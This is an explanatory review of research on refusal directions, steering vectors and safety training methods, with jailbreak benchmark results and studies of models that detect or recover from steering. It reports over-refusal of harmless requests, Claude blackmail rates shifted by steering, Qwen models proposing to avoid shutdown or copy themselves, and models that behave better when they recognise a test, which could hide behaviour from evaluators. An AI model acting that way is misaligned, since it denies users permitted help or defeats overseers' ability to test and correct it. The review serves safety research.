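Nguyen and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B by three methods. One was ordinary SFT. Another, reasoning-augmented SFT, used example answers that explain why a request is safe or harmful before responding to it. The last was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

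loss = SFT loss on preferred answer − λ × ln σ(ln(odds of preferred / odds of rejected))

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. With λ = 1, the comparison adds 0.69 to the loss when the model gives both answers the same probability, and 0.06 when the preferred answer has a probability of 0.8 and the rejected one 0.2. ORPO has no reference model, so the earlier derivation from a KL penalty doesn't apply.

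Nguyen and colleagues tested each version on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which include direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. They used a safety classifier to identify harmful answers. They also counted how many of 250 harmless requests that look dangerous each version refused.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Refusals of harmless requests |
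|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
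| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO produced the fewest harmful answers in every model. In Gemma, it cut the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 3.4%, compared with 44.2% for SFT. A general reluctance to answer doesn't explain this gap, because the SFT version refused slightly more of the harmless requests. The gap is 3.1 in log-odds before any steering, so a vector that shifted the log-odds of both versions equally would still leave the ORPO version giving fewer harmful answers.

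The training data may account for part of ORPO's lead. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts, which seem to come entirely from the safety dataset. Nguyen and colleagues left out methods such as RLHF because training each model on its own new answers would have made the comparison less controlled, so the results don't cover the reinforcement learning that many developers use.

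### Changes in the refusal direction

Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the SFT and ORPO directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8.

Training with reasoning also changed where the refusal signal was strong. In Llama and Qwen, the signal peaked partway through the network after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually after training with reasoning. A more spread-out signal might be harder to control from a few layers, which would make models trained with reasoning more resistant. The steering tests supported this in Qwen but not in Gemma.

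### Steering toward refusal

Most of the steering tests pushed models toward refusal, to see whether this would stop jailbreaks. The table shows results on 250 WildJailbreak prompts at the highest steering strength tested. Where the researchers steered at two sets of layers, it gives the result for the more effective set. Accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, unsteered | Harmful answers, steered | Change in log-odds | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered |
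|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% | 35.2% | −0.3 | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0% | 17.2% | −1.0 | 43.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% | 2.8% | −0.1 | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% | 5.6% | −2.1 | 59.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 32.4% | 30.8% | −0.1 | 64.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% | 7.6% | −0.9 | 49.5% | 34.0% |

Llama isn't in the table because modest steering reduced its accuracy to between 0% and 4%, however it was trained. Even without steering, its accuracy was 28.5% to 35.5% on questions where guessing would score 25%.

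Some of the apparent safety gains may come from damaged text, since gibberish isn't harmful. The SFT version of Qwen lost about half its accuracy at the highest steering strength. But at half that strength, its rate of harmful answers had fallen to 15.6% with no loss of accuracy, so the vector had a real effect.

Training with reasoning made Gemma respond strongly to steering and left Qwen almost unresponsive. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's written reasoning amplifies the vector's effect, but the Qwen model trained this way also writes out its reasoning. There is no reason to expect safety training to make a model resist steering toward refusal, so Qwen's weak response probably has another cause. The comparisons are rough because the steered layers differed between versions and each result comes from a single run.

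### Steering away from refusal

Steering away from refusal is a more direct test of the hypothesis, but Nguyen and colleagues report it for only two of the nine trained models. They steered this way to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and checked whether harmful answers increased.

In the ORPO version of Gemma, refusals of harmless requests fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful answers to jailbreak prompts rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In the SFT version of Qwen, refusals of harmless requests fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, and harmful answers rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. Accuracy on the knowledge test did not fall in either model.

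Gemma's low starting rate of harmful answers would hide most of any increase, so the small change observed is weak evidence that ORPO protected the model. Refusals of harmless requests fell by about 0.6 in log-odds. A shift of the same size in harmful answers would have raised their rate only from 3.2% to 5.6%, or from eight to 14 answers in 250. The researchers counted ten at the highest steering strength and 13 at a lower one. Such small differences mean little, because two runs of the same Gemma model gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

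The same calculation for Qwen predicts a rise from 31.2% to about 50%, so harmful answers increased less than refusals of harmless requests decreased, possibly because a model that stops refusing doesn't always give a harmful answer. The two tests can't show whether SFT or ORPO makes a model more resistant, since they also used different base models.

### Changing the preference data and the reward

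Bhalla and colleagues compared more training methods, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from SFT versions of four models and gave each ordinary DPO training. All four became more likely to answer harmful requests. Ai2, which develops Olmo, gives the example of a request for dangerous instructions as part of a fictional story. Part of the increase came from training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer declined.

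Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this loss of safety. Filtering removed up to 5% of the training pairs, choosing those whose preferred answers complied and whose rejected answers refused. Reward shaping kept the pairs but adjusted the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(m + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here m is the usual DPO margin between the two answers, and s⁺ and s⁻ measure how strongly the preferred and rejected answers activate the refusal direction. Because λ is negative, the adjustment favors refusals.

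Suppose m = 0, λ = −2, the preferred answer complies (s⁺ = −1) and the rejected one refuses (s⁻ = 1). The adjustment is −2 × −2 = 4, which cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.02, so the model learns little from this pair. If the refusal is preferred instead, the adjustment is −4 and the loss rises to 4.02, so training pushes the model strongly toward refusing.

The remaining methods steered the model during training. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across several safety tests, with each method at its best setting. "Steering" is the version meant to amplify refusal.

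| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping | DPO with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 9.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Reward shaping produced the lowest rate in every model, but it somewhat reduced helpfulness. The Llama version with reward shaping complied with 84.4% of benign requests written like jailbreaks, compared with 98.8% after ordinary DPO.

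### Testing the old refusal vector

Next, Bhalla and colleagues steered the trained models on 200 prompts not used to compute any vector. They varied the steering strength in both directions and used a classifier to record refusals and harmful answers. They steered each version first with the SFT model's refusal vector and then with one computed from that version's own activations, in case training had only rotated the refusal direction.

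The refusal rates followed S-shaped curves, as Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds formula predicts. After ordinary DPO, filtering or reward shaping, the SFT vector still controlled refusals, and in most cases its effects were fairly similar to those of the model's own vector. Reward shaping had made the models much safer, so this is evidence that even very effective safety training needn't reduce the effect of each unit of steering on refusal.

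The vector here came from an SFT model, after refusal training had begun. Du and colleagues instead took a refusal direction from a base model and found that it barely worked in a Llama chat model. The two findings are consistent if SFT creates most of the new refusal mechanism and preference training mostly keeps it.

The result also bears on the weaker malice steering that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in Olmo 3 7B after DPO. If DPO had made the model less responsive to vectors in general, refusal vectors should have weakened too. They mostly kept working, so the weakening seems more specific to malice, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

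### Training a model while steering it

The exception was the version that applied steering during training to amplify refusal. Bhalla and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward compliance while it processed the preferred answers in selected training pairs, so that it would learn a stronger tendency to refuse to make up for the push. After training, steering the model toward compliance had less effect with both the SFT vector and the model's own vector, though the reduction was smaller with its own.

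Training can compensate for a constant steering vector in two ways. Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal, the training target is refusal log-odds of 3, and the vector subtracts 2 from them. The model could raise its unsteered log-odds to 5 and remain just as sensitive to the vector, or keep them at 3 and become insensitive to it. If someone later tripled the vector, the sensitive model would have log-odds of 5 − 6 = −1 and refuse 27% of the time, while the insensitive model would still refuse 95% of the time.

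The curves suggest that training partly made the model harder to steer. A higher starting refusal rate could also make a curve look flat at low strengths, but reward shaping produced safer models whose vectors still worked. The loss was smaller with the model's own vector, which suggests that training had also partly rotated the refusal direction. Bhalla and colleagues plot the curves without summarizing the loss in a single number, so it is hard to tell how much protection the training would offer.

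These models resisted steering but were not the safest against jailbreaks. The 70-billion-parameter version trained with amplifying steering gave harmful answers 17.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the reward-shaped version. A developer who tested only jailbreak prompts could not tell which model was harder to steer.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried steering the model toward refusal while it processed rejected answers. The vector then accounted for the refusals in those answers, so training pushed the model less toward unlearning refusal. This "explaining away" method reduced harmful answers in the 70-billion-parameter model to 8.8% and left the refusal vector usable. Steering during training therefore doesn't always produce resistance. Resistance seems to depend on whether the model can lower its training loss by counteracting the vector.

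### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

Amplifying steering uses one vector, chosen in advance. Latent adversarial training instead searches for harmful changes to the activations as training goes on. In the log-odds model, if the added vector can have any direction but a length of at most ε, the most it can lower the log-odds of refusal is

largest drop = ε‖w‖

The earlier weights, w = (0.18, 0.24), have length 0.3, so a vector of length 5 can lower the log-odds by at most 1.5. Rotating the weights, as in the earlier example, would make one vector ineffective, but another vector of length 5 could still lower the log-odds by 1.5. To withstand every vector of that length, the model has to raise its unsteered log-odds or become less sensitive overall by shortening its weights. In theory, latent adversarial training should therefore protect against a wider range of vectors than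 training with one vector does. This argument applies only to changes no larger than those used in training, and it assumes a linear model, but real networks aren't linear.

Circuit breakers, another method from 2024, train a model to shift its activations on harmful inputs away from their original values while keeping its activations on ordinary inputs the same. Suppose later layers use the weights (0.18, 0.24) to read the information needed for a harmful answer. The original activation (3, 4) gives 1.5, but the new activation (4, −3) gives 0, so those layers no longer receive the information. Unlike refusal training, this method could still work after a jailbreak gets the model to answer.

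*HARC* compares circuit breakers with SFT and DPO on four kinds of jailbreak, using a judge model's ratings to score average harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table also includes over-refusal rates and results for HARC, the method the paper introduces.

| Added training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
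| None | 0.43 | 10.9% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| SFT | 0.16 | 23.9% | 0.26 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.07 | 48.8% | 0.32 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.12 | 11.3% | 0.51 | 5.7% |
| HARC | 0.09 | 3.5% | 0.13 | 2.6% |

Circuit breakers reduced harmfulness in Llama by almost three quarters and barely changed over-refusal. They were much less effective in Qwen, even after the researchers increased the amount of training. The weaker result may be due more to the implementation than to the method, since the researchers had to rewrite the training code. The attacks in this comparison were all prompts, so the scores don't show how well the trained models would withstand steering.

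### Coupling harm and refusal

HARC trains a model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions become active together. The paper found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harm signal intact, while others do the reverse. If the two signals are coupled, an attack has to suppress both. For each harmful prompt, the training adds this loss:

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

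p_harm and p_refusal are the cosines between the model's activations and the harm and refusal directions, and m is now the minimum for each cosine. With m = 0.5, a jailbreak with a harm cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. HARC applies a similar loss while the model writes its answer, because the harm signal often returns then, even when the jailbreak has suppressed it in the prompt.

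SFT and HARC used the same training data, so comparing them gives the best evidence that the coupling itself helps. HARC made both models safer than SFT did, and they refused far fewer harmless requests. But further fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could undo HARC's effect, and the researchers did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

Coupling the refusal and harmfulness directions might even make steering easier. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the harmfulness direction is (0, 1). Subtracting 3 units along the refusal direction leaves the harm signal unchanged. If training moves the harmfulness direction to (0.8, 0.6), the same subtraction lowers the harm signal by 2.4. A jailbreak that suppresses only one signal becomes less useful, but a single vector can suppress both. Whether this happens in practice depends on how later layers use the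 signals.

HARC was least effective against jailbreaks that disguise a request as computer code, because these requests produced little harm signal in the models for it to strengthen. Harmful validation could present the same problem, since the user's message may also look safe. Training that targets activations can therefore still have the gaps that the coverage claim describes.

### Training after steering becomes part of the weights

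Developers can also build a steering effect into a model's weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied whether such changes survive further training. They altered five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to suppress refusals or to make answers shorter. They then trained the altered models further with SFT or RLHF that was not meant to attack or repair them.

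On average, SFT removed 69% of the effect on refusals, while RLHF removed 2%. If the alteration had lowered a model's refusal rate from 95% to 15%, for example, removing 69% of the effect would bring the rate back up to about 70%. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each setup pushed against the altered behavior. That depends on the training data as well as the algorithm, so the result doesn't mean that SFT is generally better than RLHF at restoring refusals.

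SFT restored refusals but, on average, reversed only 0.4% of the change to the weights. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, apparently an earlier version of the study, suggests that the models developed other pathways that reduced the effect of this change. Ordinary SFT can therefore teach a model to work around an intervention, at least when the intervention is active throughout training and the data favor the opposite behavior.

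In both the amplification experiment and the SFT experiment with altered weights, the model could do better in training by reducing the intervention's effect. Ordinary refusal training includes no such intervention. This difference could explain why amplifying steering produced resistance while ordinary refusal training left the refusal vector working.

Ordinary training may still produce some resistance as a side effect. Labunets made refusal harder to remove from a small model by varying the wording of refusals in its training data, without altering any activations. The weaker response to malice steering after DPO in Olmo 3 may be another example. Training under an intervention is the only method in these experiments that directly rewards a model for resisting a steering vector, but it is probably not the only way to produce resistance.

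A better test would train two copies of one SFT model on the same safety data, one with ordinary DPO and the other with latent adversarial training. Researchers could then steer both copies toward harmful advice, toxic text and validation, with vectors computed separately for each. If latent adversarial training protected only against harmful advice, its resistance would be limited to the harms covered in training. If it also protected against validation, researchers could steer toward a harmless trait to check whether the model had become less responsive to every vector.

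## Models that notice steering or recover from it

Ordinary safety training doesn't directly train a model to counteract a steering vector, yet some chat models recover from steering partway through an answer. In the main study of this effect, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in about one in 26 responses when steered toward irrelevant subjects. Nobody has yet shown the same recovery from harmful steering. Other researchers trained models to report when they were being steered, and this training increased compliance on a test with harmful requests.

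### Restarting in the middle of an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models 38 how-to questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate compound interest. While a model answered, they steered it toward an SAE feature unrelated to the question. They excluded features that the question would normally activate and filtered out abstract ones, leaving concrete subjects such as Hawaiian tourism.

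A judge model split each response into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, for instance with "wait, that's not right". It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question. Unsteered answers averaged about 90, and the researchers adjusted the strength of each feature until first attempts averaged about 30. They then measured what they call endogenous steering resistance:

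recovery rate = share of responses with a restart × share of restarts that improve the answer

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved in about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, had recovery rates below 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 responses, so the steering evidently caused the restarts. Vectors computed from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate in Llama-3.3-70B (3.6% of 278 responses), so the effect isn't specific to SAE features.

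In one example, the researchers asked a model how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation. The second attempt scored 75 instead of 0 but still contained a stray reference to a law of optics, so recovery reduced the vector's effect without removing it.

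Restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering reduced the text to repetition before the model could recover.

Recovery became more common when the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic. With this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. About half of the restarts still failed, so the instruction made the model try more often without making each attempt more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction had the same effect.

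McKenzie and colleagues also looked for SAE features that contribute to recovery. They found 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Disabling these features cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling random features with similar activity raised it slightly, to 4.2%. The features therefore contribute somewhat to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them. On 20 new questions, disabling all 26 lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three responses in 240, which is too small to confirm the effect.

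### Noticing the error and staying on topic

A model might restart its answer because it detects the steering vector, or just because the answer so far is visibly off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic responses and had the same model continue them as its own answers, without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 2% to 3% in matching steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered ones.

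The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes a successful restart less likely. This is ordinary error correction, which doesn't require the model to detect anything unusual in its activations.

The second control tested whether recent on-topic text was enough to keep the answer on track after the restart, while the vector was still pushing the model off topic. For 447 recoveries, the researchers used a separate relevance score to compare the text after the correction with two other steered continuations.

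| Steered text | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Continuation with no on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after correcting itself | 54.5 |

An on-topic opening accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues call the other half sustained resistance. They suggest that it may occur because the wording of the correction gives unusually strong context, or because the act of correcting activates other mechanisms in the model.

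Selection may also account for part of the difference. A response counts as a recovery only if the second attempt scored higher than the first, so the 447 texts were successes by definition. The continuations in the other two rows were not filtered this way. Generating several new continuations from the point of each correction, and scoring all of them, would remove this advantage.

### Why recovery may not extend to harmful steering

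A steered model that answers a harmful request or praises a user's delusion stays on topic, unlike one that drifts into cookery when asked about closets. If off-topic text triggers restarts, neither of those harmful answers would cause one. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out abstract features because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal, and a vector for agreement or malice is probably closer to those features than to one for Hawaiian tourism. Toxic summaries are more likely to cause a restart, since insults look out of place in a news summary.

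The experiment also does not show that safety training causes recovery. It included no base models, and the researchers could not separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. They steered Llama-3.3-70B at a point in the network chosen partly because recovery was clearer there, which may have raised its recovery rate. They also calibrated every model to the same difficulty, so the results can't show whether the largest model needed more steering than the others, as the threshold claim would require. Finally, they counted only explicit restarts, so a model that drifted back to the question without comment would have scored zero.

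### Reporting an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 27B on a related ability, telling whether someone has added a vector. The experiments injected concepts such as "bread" into the model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The base version said yes about 40% of the time with an injection and 42% of the time without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a concept had been injected. The chat version reported 10.8% of injections at one strength and gave no false alarms.

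In Olmo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect steering appeared after DPO but not after SFT. In smaller training runs, every category of preference data produced it, and leaving out any one category didn't prevent it. The ability therefore seems to come from preference training in general rather than from safety examples in particular.

Refusal training may hide the ability to notice steering. When the researchers suppressed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. They suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that older Claude models also did better on such tasks in variants trained to avoid refusals. The most capable models in that study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best overall.

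### Training models to detect steering

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven chat models to report injected concepts, then examined whether detection helped them resist steering. The models were trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms. Before this training, the seven models detected 0% to 8.1% of injections.

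Their theory treats a vector as a signal against the natural variation of the activations. In two dimensions, if the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it gives

signal = α × √((v₁/σ₁)² + (v₂/σ₂)²)

For the earlier vector v = (3, 4), with α = 1, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 4, the signal is √(9 + 1), or 3.16. The vector (0, 5) has the same length but points in a direction where activations already vary a lot, so its signal is only 1.25. Detection should thus depend on direction as well as strength. In practice, it also depended on the vectors used in training. Detection was usually high for vectors similar to those and close to zero for most others of the same length.

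To measure resistance, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models toward a specific wrong answer on 150 factual questions.

| Chat model | Steered to the wrong answer, before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

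Every model became easier to steer by this measure, partly because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't be the targeted wrong one.

The safety test used 100 harmful requests and a vector toward compliance, in Qwen2.5-32B only.

| Steering | Compliance before detection training | After detection training |
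|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 23% |
| Weakest | 2% | 34% |
| Strongest | 19% | 55% |

Detection training made the model less safe at every steering strength, but most of the gap existed before any steering. Between the weakest and strongest settings, compliance rose by 17 percentage points in the original model and 21 in the trained one. In log-odds, however, the original model's rise was larger, at 2.4 compared with 0.9. The training therefore seems to have raised the starting rate of compliance without increasing the effect of each unit of steering.

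The smaller rise in log-odds isn't good evidence of resistance either. The vector came from the original model and may work better on that model. The researchers also identified compliance by matching phrases, which doesn't distinguish harmful help from garbled text.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations for why the models failed to resist steering. The first is that a model can report the signal it gets from detecting a steering vector, but nothing feeds that signal back to cancel the vector. The second is that fine-tuning damaged other abilities, including refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. They suggest training models to answer correctly despite a vector, which is similar to the training under intervention that made Bhalla and colleagues' models resistant.

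### The argument that steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, argues that simple steering will fail on more capable models. Steering works only within a range of strengths. Below that range the model recovers, and above it the model's text becomes incoherent. If the range narrows as models improve, eventually no strength will work. In the earlier worked example, the safety-trained model's text became incoherent before its rate of harmful answers reached 50%.

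The post compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which most people can ignore, and strong steering to a delusion, which impairs their thinking in general. It also reports a small experiment in which Gemma 3 models of several sizes were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while a vector steered them toward "owl". Five simple programming problems tested the models' other abilities. Small models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left them able to program, but the largest became incoherent before it gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that caused a wrong answer without breaking programming also narrowed as model size increased.

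A reader suggested that safety training might have made the open models hard to steer. The post's writer thought safety training could have this effect by accident, but favored the explanation that larger models recall well-known facts through more layers and with more redundancy. That explanation fits the experiment better, because safety training doesn't discourage naming the wrong bird. It also means the result may not extend to flattery or harmful advice, which don't require the model to contradict a well-known fact.

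Other readers objected that the method was crude and that better ones could keep up with the models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which compares 23 methods on two models, partly supports this objection. Methods that learn their intervention generally balanced effect and side effects better than simpler ones, though no steering method beat a plain prompt on that balance. The writer conceded the point about better methods but argued that having to keep inventing them would be worse than having one that lasts.

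### Tests on larger and newer models

Some evidence for a decline with size comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models on multiple-choice questions about refusal, and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each:

effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

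Here x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the decline comes between the first two, and the effect levels off above zero. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off, so it is a poor guide to other model sizes. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it. Ali and colleagues suspect that RLHF had already pushed refusal close to its maximum, leaving more room to reduce it than to increase it.

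Newer comparisons disagree on whether larger models are harder to steer. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) scored steered text for success, coherence and variety. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did significantly better than a 32-billion one in eight of 16 settings and worse in two. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), experimenters could steer five of 23 concepts in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and nine in one with 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion. Both results could hold if steering gets easier up to a few billion parameters and then harder.

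Steering toward harmful outputs shows less sign of weakening in larger models. When Cao and colleagues steered three Qwen3.5 models, coherent harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests were slightly more common in the larger ones. Steering has also worked on at least one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotion vectors changed how often it used blackmail, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes pre-release tests in which Anthropic's researchers used steering to reduce how often it said that it was in an evaluation.

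Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, argues that a more capable model need not be harder to control. A short addition to the prompt changed how often Qwen3 models proposed actions such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. The rates under encouraging and discouraging additions differed by 68 points in the 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and by 79 points in the 30-billion-parameter one. However, this evidence concerns prompts, and a larger model could follow instructions better while responding less to steering vectors.

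### The cost to protective steering

Developers and evaluators also steer models to make them safer, as Lu and colleagues did with activation capping. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a protective vector from a hostile one. Suppose resistance doubles the strength that every vector needs, while text still breaks down at a strength of 4. Harmful and protective vectors that used to work at 3 would both need 6, so both would fail because the text would break down first.

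Training a model to resist only one kind of vector would reduce this drawback, but that may be hard for refusal, because steering toward refusal often uses the same vector as steering away from it, with the sign reversed. In the log-odds model, both kinds of steering have the same slope, so training that makes a chat model less responsive to one also makes it less responsive to the other.

Whether resistance to steering does more good than harm also depends on who can access the model's activations. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorized steering, by the people responsible for a model, from unauthorized steering by attackers. Users who reach a model only through its developer's servers can't add vectors, so resistance mostly hinders the developer. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can steer it, so resistance would offer some protection, although an attacker could still fine-tune the model.

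Developers have considered steering as a safeguard in products. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable listed steering vectors among the methods for silently degrading the model's help with frontier AI development. After public objections to the hidden degradation, Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback to another model.

Safety testing may suffer more if models can notice steering or recover from it. Some models behave better when they recognize a test, which makes the results unreliable. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to its Python code more often in tests than in ordinary use. Steering the model to suppress its awareness of being tested made it behave in tests as it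 would in deployment, even though the steering vector came from the model before this training.

A model that recovered from such a vector could return to its test behavior while the evaluators believed they were seeing how it acts in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and Africa raise the related risk that a model able to detect steering could behave differently whenever someone steers it. Evaluators could check for recovery by planting a harmless habit like the type hints and confirming that the vector still changes it. That check would be less useful against detection, because a model that detected the vector might change the harmless habit and still hide the behavior the test was meant to reveal.
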